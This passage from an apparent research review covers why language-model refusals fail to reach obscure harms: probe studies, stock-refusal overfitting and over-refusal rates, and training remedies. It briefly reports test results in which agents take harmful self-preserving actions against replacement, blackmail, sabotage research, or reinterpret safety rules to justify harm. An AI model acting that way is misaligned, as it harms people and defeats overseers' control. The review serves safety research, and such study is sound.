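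Refusals in this model therefore depend on both the activations and the written reasoning. The finding comes from only one model, but it affects where to look for recognition of an obscure harm, because a model may identify the danger only while reasoning, after a probe at the end of the prompt has taken its reading. Similarly, Chua and colleagues found that in models that don't reason first, some disguised requests did not register as harmful until the model was writing the answer. The harm signal can also fade during reasoning, as Yong and Bach found, so a single reading is not enough.

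### What a probe may detect instead of harm

A probe can score well without detecting harm. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) reports accurate probes for 55 narrow kinds of harm, but each kind had only ten harmful prompts, which were compared with everyday instructions. The probes could have told the two groups apart by topic or phrasing alone.

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes that were over 98% accurate on prompts from the datasets used in training, but detected only 0% to 43% of the harmful prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench. Classifiers that only counted words and short phrases did almost as well as the probes on the original datasets. When the researchers replaced the harmful part of each prompt with something harmless, so that a request about a bomb became one about bread, the probes still classified most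 of the prompts as harmful.

The drop to 0% probably overstates how much worse the probes became at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. A probe may still score harmful prompts higher even when all the scores in a new dataset fall below its threshold. Tsatsos (2026) saw a large shift of this kind in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, where a threshold that caught 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts caught only 19–34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench.

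Tsatsos also compared probes on four models with classifiers given only the text. On XSTest, where harmful and harmless prompts use the same alarming words, the probes had AUCs of 0.88–0.93 and the best text classifier had 0.73. On OR-Bench, the probes had 0.67–0.84 and the best text classifier had 0.64, so the weakest probe was only slightly better. The probes evidently detect something beyond vocabulary, but how much depends on the test.

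Refusal directions are also sensitive to particular words. When Zhang and colleagues added an unrelated alarm word to a prompt, the activations moved along a refusal-linked direction regardless of what the prompt asked for. In all eight models they tested, refusals rose more when the shift was larger.

A harm signal may add little even if it reflects more than vocabulary. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) compared 38 ways of reading harm from 15 open models. Signals independent of the decision to refuse did no better than a classifier based on the text's meaning. At the same false-alarm rate, they caught no more reworded harmful prompts than the model already refused.

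The choice of prompts is another weakness. Arditi et al. took their harmful prompts from AdvBench, HarmBench and two similar sets, and Chua et al. and Orgad et al. both used AdvBench to find their directions or weights. AdvBench prompts are largely about bombs, hacking and identity theft, so a direction averaged over them may look general but cover only well-known harms.

### A probe test for obscure harms

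No published study seems to have trained a probe on well-known harms and tested it on obscure harms of equal severity. The test would need harmful prompts of both kinds, all plainly worded, each paired with a harmless prompt on the same subject. A researcher would then:

1. Train a probe on the well-known pairs, choosing the layer by how well the probe works on well-known topics left out of its training.
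2. Apply it unchanged to new well-known pairs and to the obscure pairs.
3. Train a second probe on some of the obscure pairs and test it on the others, to find out how well any probe could do.
4. Train a text-only classifier on the same well-known pairs as the first probe, for comparison.
5. Record which requests the model refuses.

Suppose the first probe has an AUC of 0.93 on new well-known pairs and the text classifier manages only 0.60 on the obscure ones. Here are four invented outcomes:

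| First probe, obscure pairs | Second probe, obscure pairs | Harmful obscure requests refused | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.92 | 88% | The model has a general harm signal and its refusals follow it |
| 0.90 | 0.92 | 40% | The model represents the harm but often doesn't refuse |
| 0.60 | 0.90 | 40% | The model represents these harms differently from well-known ones |
| 0.55 | 0.58 | 40% | The model probably doesn't represent the harm |

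The last result would be the least certain, because a linear probe can miss information that the model stores in a more complicated form or spreads across layers. Asking the model to explain the hazard would help show whether it lacks the knowledge. If the text classifier had matched the first probe at 0.90, the first two results would not show a general harm signal, because the wording alone could have produced them.

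The researcher should also check the strength of the signal. A probe might score the harmful prompt above its harmless partner in almost every obscure pair, even though only 30% of those harmful prompts pass a threshold that catches 90% of the new well-known ones. The model would then represent the harm, but perhaps too weakly to trigger a refusal. To test this, the researcher could slightly strengthen the first probe's direction while the model reads the obscure prompts. If refusals rose much more for the harmful prompts than for their harmless partners, a weak signal was probably part of the problem.

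Anyone can run this test on an open model, but usually only the developer can read a commercial model's activations. The directions and shared weights described above come from open models with at most 72 billion parameters, and often fewer than ten billion, so they may not carry over to the largest systems. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes probes that Google built to detect cyber misuse of its commercial models, and reports that they too become less reliable when prompts differ from those in training.

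## Changing the training so that refusals extend further

A developer who finds that a model helps with an obscure harm can add refusals of that harm to the training data. This may well fix that problem, but nobody can list every obscure harm in advance, so changes that also improve refusals of harms missing from the training data are more valuable. Researchers have tried changing the responses in the training data, the harmless requests included with the harmful ones, the reasoning before an answer, and the range of harms covered. Nearly all of them tested the results on well-known harms.

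### Changing the response

Refusals in safety datasets usually combine a stock sentence, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", with a reason. The stock sentence is much the same for every harmful request, so a model can learn when to produce it from anything those requests have in common, including alarming words. The reason varies with the request, so the model has to use more of the request's meaning to produce a suitable one.

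In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) tested whether the stock sentence causes over-refusal. They trained four base models on 1,024 everyday instructions and 256 harmful requests, varying only the structure of the responses to the harmful requests. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B then complied with XSTest's safe prompts and with two sets of harmful ones.

| Responses to harmful requests in training | Safe prompts (XSTest) | Harmful prompts (AdvBench) | Harmful prompts (MaliciousInstruct) |
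|---|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal, then a reason | 39% | 2% | 2% |
| Stock refusal only | 48% | 3% | 2% |
| Reason, then a stock refusal | 60% | 2% | 4% |
| Reason only | 71% | 2% | 6% |
| Reason only, naming the specific harm | 80% | 4% | 5% |

Removing the stock sentence and keeping the reason raised compliance with safe prompts by 32 percentage points. The last row comes from responses that name what the user asked for, such as counterfeiting money, and explain what is wrong with it. When the reasons referred only to "this kind of behaviour", compliance with safe prompts was 66%.

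The loss in safety seems to be small. MaliciousInstruct has only 100 prompts, so a rise from 2% to 6% is four more harmful answers, which could be chance. When Kim and Kim used GPT-5.1 as the judge instead, models trained with and without the stock sentence differed by at most 3 points on harmful prompts, and neither version was consistently safer.

Models trained on only the first sentence of each reason, which is about as long as a stock refusal, still complied with far more safe prompts than models trained on stock refusals alone, so length doesn't explain the benefit. Part of the benefit comes from avoiding repetition. Starting every reason with "Thank you for asking!" lowered compliance with safe prompts from 71% to 44%, although the phrase has nothing to do with refusing. Using 15 differently worded refusals instead of one raised compliance from 39% to 55%, still well below the 71%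 with reasons.

### Attaching refusals to keywords

Kim and Kim also directly tested whether a model can learn to associate a stock refusal with a particular word. They chose five keywords (drug, kill, money, steal and shoot) and trained five versions of the model on the same 256 harmful requests. For each version, they added the stock refusal only to the responses to requests containing one particular keyword, about 51 in all, while the other responses gave only reasons. They then asked every version 50 harmless questions for each keyword.

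The table compares compliance when the training data paired the stock refusal with the keyword in the question, when it paired the refusal with one of the other four keywords, and when it contained no stock refusals.

| Keyword in the harmless question | Refusal attached to this keyword | Refusal attached to another keyword (average) | No stock refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | 70% | 83% | 80% |
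| Kill | 76% | 82.5% | 82% |
| Money | 36% | 42% | 60% |
| Steal | 52% | 65.5% | 64% |
| Shoot | 72% | 88.5% | 88% |

For every keyword, compliance was lowest in the version that attached the refusal to that word, averaging 11 points below the other four versions. This is good evidence of lexical overfitting, because the versions had the same harmful requests and differed only in which responses contained the stock sentence.

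The effect is less specific for some keywords than for others. Compliance with the "money" questions fell from 60% to 36% when the refusal was attached to "money", but it also fell to 42% when the refusal was attached to another word. Only the 6-point difference is specific to "money", and with 50 questions per keyword, that is three answers.

These results show how to reduce over-refusal, but not that a model will refuse obscure harms more often. The closest test is SORRY-Bench, which covers 44 topics. Removing the stock sentence changed harmful compliance on it from 27% to 29% for Llama and from 20% to 19% for Mistral 7B. The change probably made the models rely less on alarm words without making them better at spotting harmful intent. Reasons that name the specific harm might help more with obscure subjects because they explain what makes a request dangerous, but someone who understands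 the hazard would have to write or check them.

### Refusals that later training erases

Stock refusals may also be easy to lose. Developers and their customers often train a finished model further on harmless material, which can weaken its refusals. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) argues that this happens partly because refusals have narrowed to a few stock phrases. Half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's responses to 1,000 harmful requests began with the same words. For 1,000 harmless requests, the most common opening began only about 1% of responses.

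The researchers then trained a model to answer harmful requests with either a fixed refusal or a fixed sentence unrelated to safety. It learned both almost perfectly within about 100 training steps. They conclude that learning a stock refusal is more like memorising a string than learning to respond to what a request means. The model still had to distinguish harmful requests from the harmless ones in the same training data, but could have done so by their wording.

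In the main experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained three models on 9,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful requests. The responses to the harmful requests were either fixed refusals or varied explanations that fitted the request. They then trained each model on 10,000 more harmless examples. The table shows harmful compliance on AdvBench before and after this second round.

| Model | Fixed refusals, before | Fixed refusals, after | Varied responses, before | Varied responses, after |
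|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.3% | 74.8% | 28.8% | 58.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.9% | 86.5% | 10.5% | 70.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 41.9% | 79.8% | 35.1% | 60.6% |

All three models ended up safer with varied responses, but only Llama clearly kept more of its safety. Its rate rose by 26 points, compared with 38 after training on fixed refusals. Qwen's rate rose by 30 points with varied responses and 26 with fixed refusals, so it finished safer only because it had started safer. All three models lost much of their safety with either type of response, so a developer should test refusals again after any further training.

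Over-refusal on XSTest was about the same with both kinds of response, which seems to conflict with Kim and Kim's results. The results probably differ because the varied responses could still contain a refusal, whereas Kim and Kim had removed the refusal entirely.

### Matching the harmless examples to the harmful ones

Safety data usually includes harmless requests with helpful answers, so that the model doesn't learn to refuse everything. But if the harmful requests are about forging records and the harmless ones are about recipes, the model can distinguish them by subject alone. It may then refuse an honest question about keeping records.

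*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* describes a way to make closer matches:

1. GPT-4o picks out the harmless parts of a harmful training request. In a request for help making a video in which actors pose as genuine customers, these include making a video and endorsing a product.
2. It writes a new request that keeps those parts and removes the harm.
3. The researchers give the new request to GPT-4o and try again if it refuses to answer.
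4. They train the model to answer these new requests helpfully while refusing the originals.

A model trained the usual way often refuses the new requests. An "uncensored" version of Llama 3 8B refused 3.6% of them before refusal training and 71.4% afterwards, even though the training had included ordinary harmless examples.

The researchers then compared about 22,000 general harmless examples with only 248 matched ones:

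| Test on the uncensored Llama 3 8B | Before refusal training | With general examples | With matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths problems refused | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| Everyday requests refused (Koala) | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| Harmless JailbreakBench requests refused | 10.0% | 96.0% | 56.0% |
| OR-Bench-Hard prompts refused | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| Harmful SORRY-Bench prompts answered | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |

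The matched examples greatly reduced over-refusal with about a ninetieth of the data, though the model still refused more harmless requests than before refusal training. When the researchers matched the examples less closely, using rewordings that dropped a detail of the original request, refusals of everyday requests rose from 21.1% to 54.6%.

The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit. A model that refuses 96% of school maths problems has learned to refuse almost anything, and ordinary refusal training rarely goes that wrong. The benefit was smaller when the researchers trained the same model by reinforcement learning, which rewards good responses instead of supplying them. With general examples, the model refused none of the maths problems and 67% of the harmless JailbreakBench requests. Matched examples lowered refusals of those harmless requests to 18%, but harmful compliance on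 SORRY-Bench rose from 8.2% to 25.3%. All these figures depend on searching for set phrases, which Jordan found unreliable.

The method is particularly weak on obscure harms, and the researchers did not test it on them. It counts a rewritten request as harmless if GPT-4o answers it, but GPT-4o may answer because it fails to detect a specialist hazard. The developer would then be training the model to help with something dangerous. For specialist subjects, an expert should therefore check the rewritten requests before the developer trains on them.

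### Training the model to reason first

Training on short refusals does little to teach a model to work out what an unusual request would lead to. In *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge for Enhancing Safety*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) measured how far such training extends, then tried training models to reason about safety before answering.

They first trained Llama 3.1 8B on 800 harmful requests with short refusals and 2,500 helpful examples. The model then gave harmful answers to only 7.5% of ordinary harmful prompts, but to an average of 58% of requests in four unfamiliar forms, which disguised a harmful purpose in different ways. Training on more data of the same kind, with 5,000 harmful requests and 30,000 helpful examples, lowered the rate on ordinary prompts to 3.5% but did not lower the average on the unfamiliar forms, which was 61%.

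Wang and colleagues explain this with a bound from *domain adaptation*, the study of how systems trained on one kind of data perform on another:

ε_test ≤ ε_train + d(train, test) + λ

- **ε_test** is the error on the new kind of request, in this case the harmful compliance rate.
- **ε_train** is the error on requests like those in training.
- **d(train, test)** is the distance between the two kinds of request as the model represents them internally. It is small if the model represents a disguised harmful request much like a plain one.
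- **λ** is the error that would remain even if this type of model made the best possible use of what it represents.

For the model trained on more data, ε_train is 0.035 and ε_test is about 0.61. If the bound holds, d and λ must add up to at least 0.58, and adding more ordinary harmful prompts can lower the bound by at most 0.035. To lower it much further, a developer has to change how the model represents unfamiliar requests. If a model has never learned that a substance is toxic, training it to refuse bomb-making requests won't teach it that. This is a different problem, which probably belongs in λ.

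The bound is an upper limit, so a large distance allows a high error rate but doesn't guarantee one. Wang and colleagues plotted the model's activations instead of calculating the distance. In the plot, ordinary harmful prompts lay apart from harmless ones, while the unfamiliar forms were mixed in with the harmless ones. This is suggestive evidence at best, because the plot reduces thousands of dimensions to two.

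They also argue that the model already knew enough to refuse the disguised requests. When they let it answer each request up to 128 times and kept the best response, harmful compliance fell by an average of 60%. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model that refused at random 3% of the time would have a 98% chance of refusing at least once in 128 attempts (1 − 0.97^128), whatever it knew about the request.

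For the new training data, GPT-4o wrote step-by-step reasoning that assessed each harmful request and ended in a refusal. The researchers removed examples that didn't follow their guidelines, then trained the model to produce the reasoning without seeing the guidelines. Average harmful compliance on the four unfamiliar forms fell from 61% to 16%, and on ordinary prompts it fell to zero. For a 70-billion-parameter model, harmful compliance on the unfamiliar forms fell from 69% to 15%.

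Reasoning alone was not always enough. On one of the unfamiliar forms, a smaller version of the experiment gave these rates:

| Training | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|
| Short refusals | 31.5% |
| Reasoning | 30.0% |
| Reasoning, with the model scoring the safety of its own steps | 11.0% |
| The same, with the final answer explicitly based on the score | 4.5% |

Without the last requirement, the model sometimes gave its reasoning the lowest safety score and then answered harmfully anyway. This resembles the excuses that Yong and Bach found in models trained to reason about maths and code. A developer therefore has to train the model to act on its safety assessment as well as to make one.

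The reasoning makes each response longer and slower, but it didn't lower average scores on coding, maths and tool use. Wang and colleagues did not report over-refusal rates, so some of the improvement could come from general caution. They also tested unfamiliar forms of request rather than obscure harms. The nearest evidence on specialist hazards is that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better on SoSBench with thinking enabled, though that did not test this kind of training.

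### Teaching the reasons behind the rules

OpenAI researchers introduced a related method, *deliberative alignment*, in 2024. It teaches a model written safety rules and trains it to reason about them before answering. Work in 2026 has added training on why the rules exist.

The same training examples can fit several principles, and *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) shows that documents explaining the examples can affect what a model learns from them. The researchers first trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on documents that explained preferences for certain cheeses by a concern for affordability, and another copy on documents that explained them by a liking for American things. They then trained both copies on identical conversations expressing those preferences. The first copy then preferred cheaper options in subjects such as art and transport, while the second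 took more pro-American positions on political questions.

The researchers applied the same method to safety. In their tests, an AI agent learns that its company may replace it and has a chance to prevent this by doing something harmful. The table shows how often two models took the harmful action.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before the safety training | 68% | 54% |
| Examples with reasoning, based on deliberative alignment | 48% | 14% |
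| Documents explaining the principles, then examples | 5% | 7% |

The advantage may depend on how much data the developer has. With up to 80,000 examples, Qwen3-32B did about as well with reasoning alone as with the documents.

Li and colleagues also compared two ways of expanding a short list of rules. Explaining each rule's purpose and adding more detailed rules both improved behaviour, but explanations did more to stop the model from reinterpreting a safety rule to justify doing harm. In Qwen2.5-32B, the rate of such reinterpretation fell from 20% to 2% with explanations and to 12% with extra rules.

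*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports similar findings from Anthropic's training. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of tests that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Training on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well lowered the rate only to 15%. When the training responses also discussed the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%.

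A very different set of examples, in which a user asks for advice about an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives a thoughtful answer, worked better still. Three million tokens of these examples did as well as about 85 million tokens of the scenarios resembling the tests, and the resulting model behaved better in a broader assessment. The content of the answers mattered a great deal. When the researchers skipped a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles, the misconduct rate was 19%.

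These experiments make training on principles a promising approach to obscure harms, since a principle can cover a case that no example mentions. But both measured how agents behave when tempted, not whether a chatbot refuses a user's request. Li and colleagues' training documents also discussed self-preservation, the motive that their tests examined. To find out whether principles help with obscure harms, a researcher would need to teach a model a general principle, such as protecting people who rely on safety records, and test the model on harms that the training documents never mention.

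### Widening the range of harms

Adding more kinds of harm to the training data seems the most obvious remedy, but few studies have varied the range of harms while keeping the number of examples fixed. Del Pinal and colleagues compared broad and narrow training this way. However, their broad training data could include the harm being tested, so the comparison doesn't show how much breadth helps with harms missing from the data.

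Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, compared safety examples chosen at random with the same number spread evenly across categories of harm. They added the examples to 20,000 everyday instructions and trained Llama 2 7B on the mixture. The table gives the average harmfulness of the model's responses to 700 harmful prompts, on a scale from 0 to 4. Without safety examples, the score was 2.37.

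| Safety examples | Chosen at random | Balanced across categories |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.16 | 2.13 |
| 150 | 1.48 | 1.32 |
| 250 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| 500 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 1,000 | 0.57 | 0.53 |

Balancing the categories helped slightly at most sizes, but most of the differences are within the reported margins of error. Adding more examples helped much more. Going from 150 to 250 random examples lowered the score by 0.53, over three times as much as balancing the 150. But more examples also increased over-refusal.

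Balancing made almost no difference with 50 examples, where it should have helped most if it worked mainly by including rare categories. A category that makes up 2% of the pool would be missing from about 36% of random samples of 50 (0.98^50) but from 5% of samples of 150. However, an average over all the prompts could hide a large improvement in one rare category. Pham and colleagues also left no category out of training, so their results provide little evidence about harms that the data omits.

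In *Characterizing Model-Native Skills*, Kang, Dabas and colleagues (2026) chose 50 to 100 disguised harmful prompts for training, picking those whose activations in the model differed as much as possible. After training on 100 of these, Mistral 7B refused 498 of 2,000 test prompts, compared with 461 after training on random ones. The chosen prompts did better than random ones at every training-set size, but never by more than 2 percentage points, and they varied more in their disguises than in their harms.

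More varied training data doesn't always help guard models either. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) reports that adding another kind of misbehaviour to the training data consistently improved the detection of scheming, in which an AI deceptively pursues its own aims. For some other kinds of misbehaviour, the addition had little effect on detection or made it worse.

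The most encouraging result for rarely trained harms came from changing the order of the examples. Kumar and colleagues gave each training prompt to a model without refusals and compared its response with the safe and unsafe ones in the data:

margin = similarity to the safe response − similarity to the unsafe response

An example with similarities of 0.8 and 0.5 has a margin of 0.3 and counts as easy. One with 0.4 and 0.7 has a margin of −0.3 and counts as hard. The researchers trained the model in three stages, from the easiest third of the data to the hardest, and introduced harder examples gradually within each stage. Each stage started with the model from the previous one.

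In categories that each made up less than 5% of the training prompts, the method reduced harmful compliance to 7.5%, from 29.7% with standard preference training. For malware and cyberattacks, harmful compliance fell from 24.2% to 3.8%. Over-refusal on XSTest stayed at or near zero, and the method needs no additional safety data.

Kumar and colleagues emphasise that the rare categories improved most, by 22 points compared with 12 for the common ones. But the relative improvements were almost equal, with harmful answers falling by 75% in the rare categories and by 73% in the common ones (from 16.5% to 4.4%). The new order seems to have made refusals more reliable in general without specifically correcting for thin coverage. That would still be useful for obscure harms, but the rare categories included familiar harms such as fraud, and every category had at least some training examples.

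### Choosing a remedy

The right change depends on why the model failed, so a developer should diagnose the failure before collecting more data.

| What the tests show | What to change first | What to check afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The model refuses harmless requests that contain alarm words | Replace stock refusals with specific reasons, and add closely matched harmless requests | Whether it still refuses harmful requests, especially plainly worded ones |
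| It refuses plain requests but not unfamiliar forms of them | Train it to reason about safety and to base its answer on the result | Over-refusal, and new forms that the training did not include |
| It cannot explain the hazard | Teach it about the hazard, or screen requests with a system that knows the subject | Whether it now recognises the hazard under other names |
| It recognises the harm when asked but helps anyway | Train the link between its assessment and its answer | Whether its reasoning contains excuses for helping |
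| It does badly on a harm that is rare in the training data | Add examples of that harm, and try training from easy to hard | Related harms that are still missing from the data |
| It loses its refusals after further training | Use varied responses that fit the request, and include safety examples in the later training | Refusal rates after every round of training |
| The developer's policy permits the answer | Leave the training alone, and correct the judge or reconsider the policy | Whether the answers leave out seriously dangerous details |

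Some of these diagnoses are easy to confirm. If a model recognises a harm but helps anyway, the developer can first add an instruction to assess each request before responding, as Meguimtsop and Acuna did. If refusals rise sharply, training the model to apply its knowledge of the hazard is probably worth the expense. If refusals don't change, the developer should check again whether the model understands the hazard.

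Remedies can also work against each other. Matched harmless examples reduced over-refusal but led to more harmful answers, while adding safety examples reduced harmful answers but increased over-refusal. A developer who combines remedies should therefore add one at a time and measure both kinds of error after each.

Once a developer adds an obscure harm to the training data, that harm is no longer a fair test of whether refusals extend to new harms. The developer should therefore set aside several obscure harms before changing the training, and use them only for the final test.
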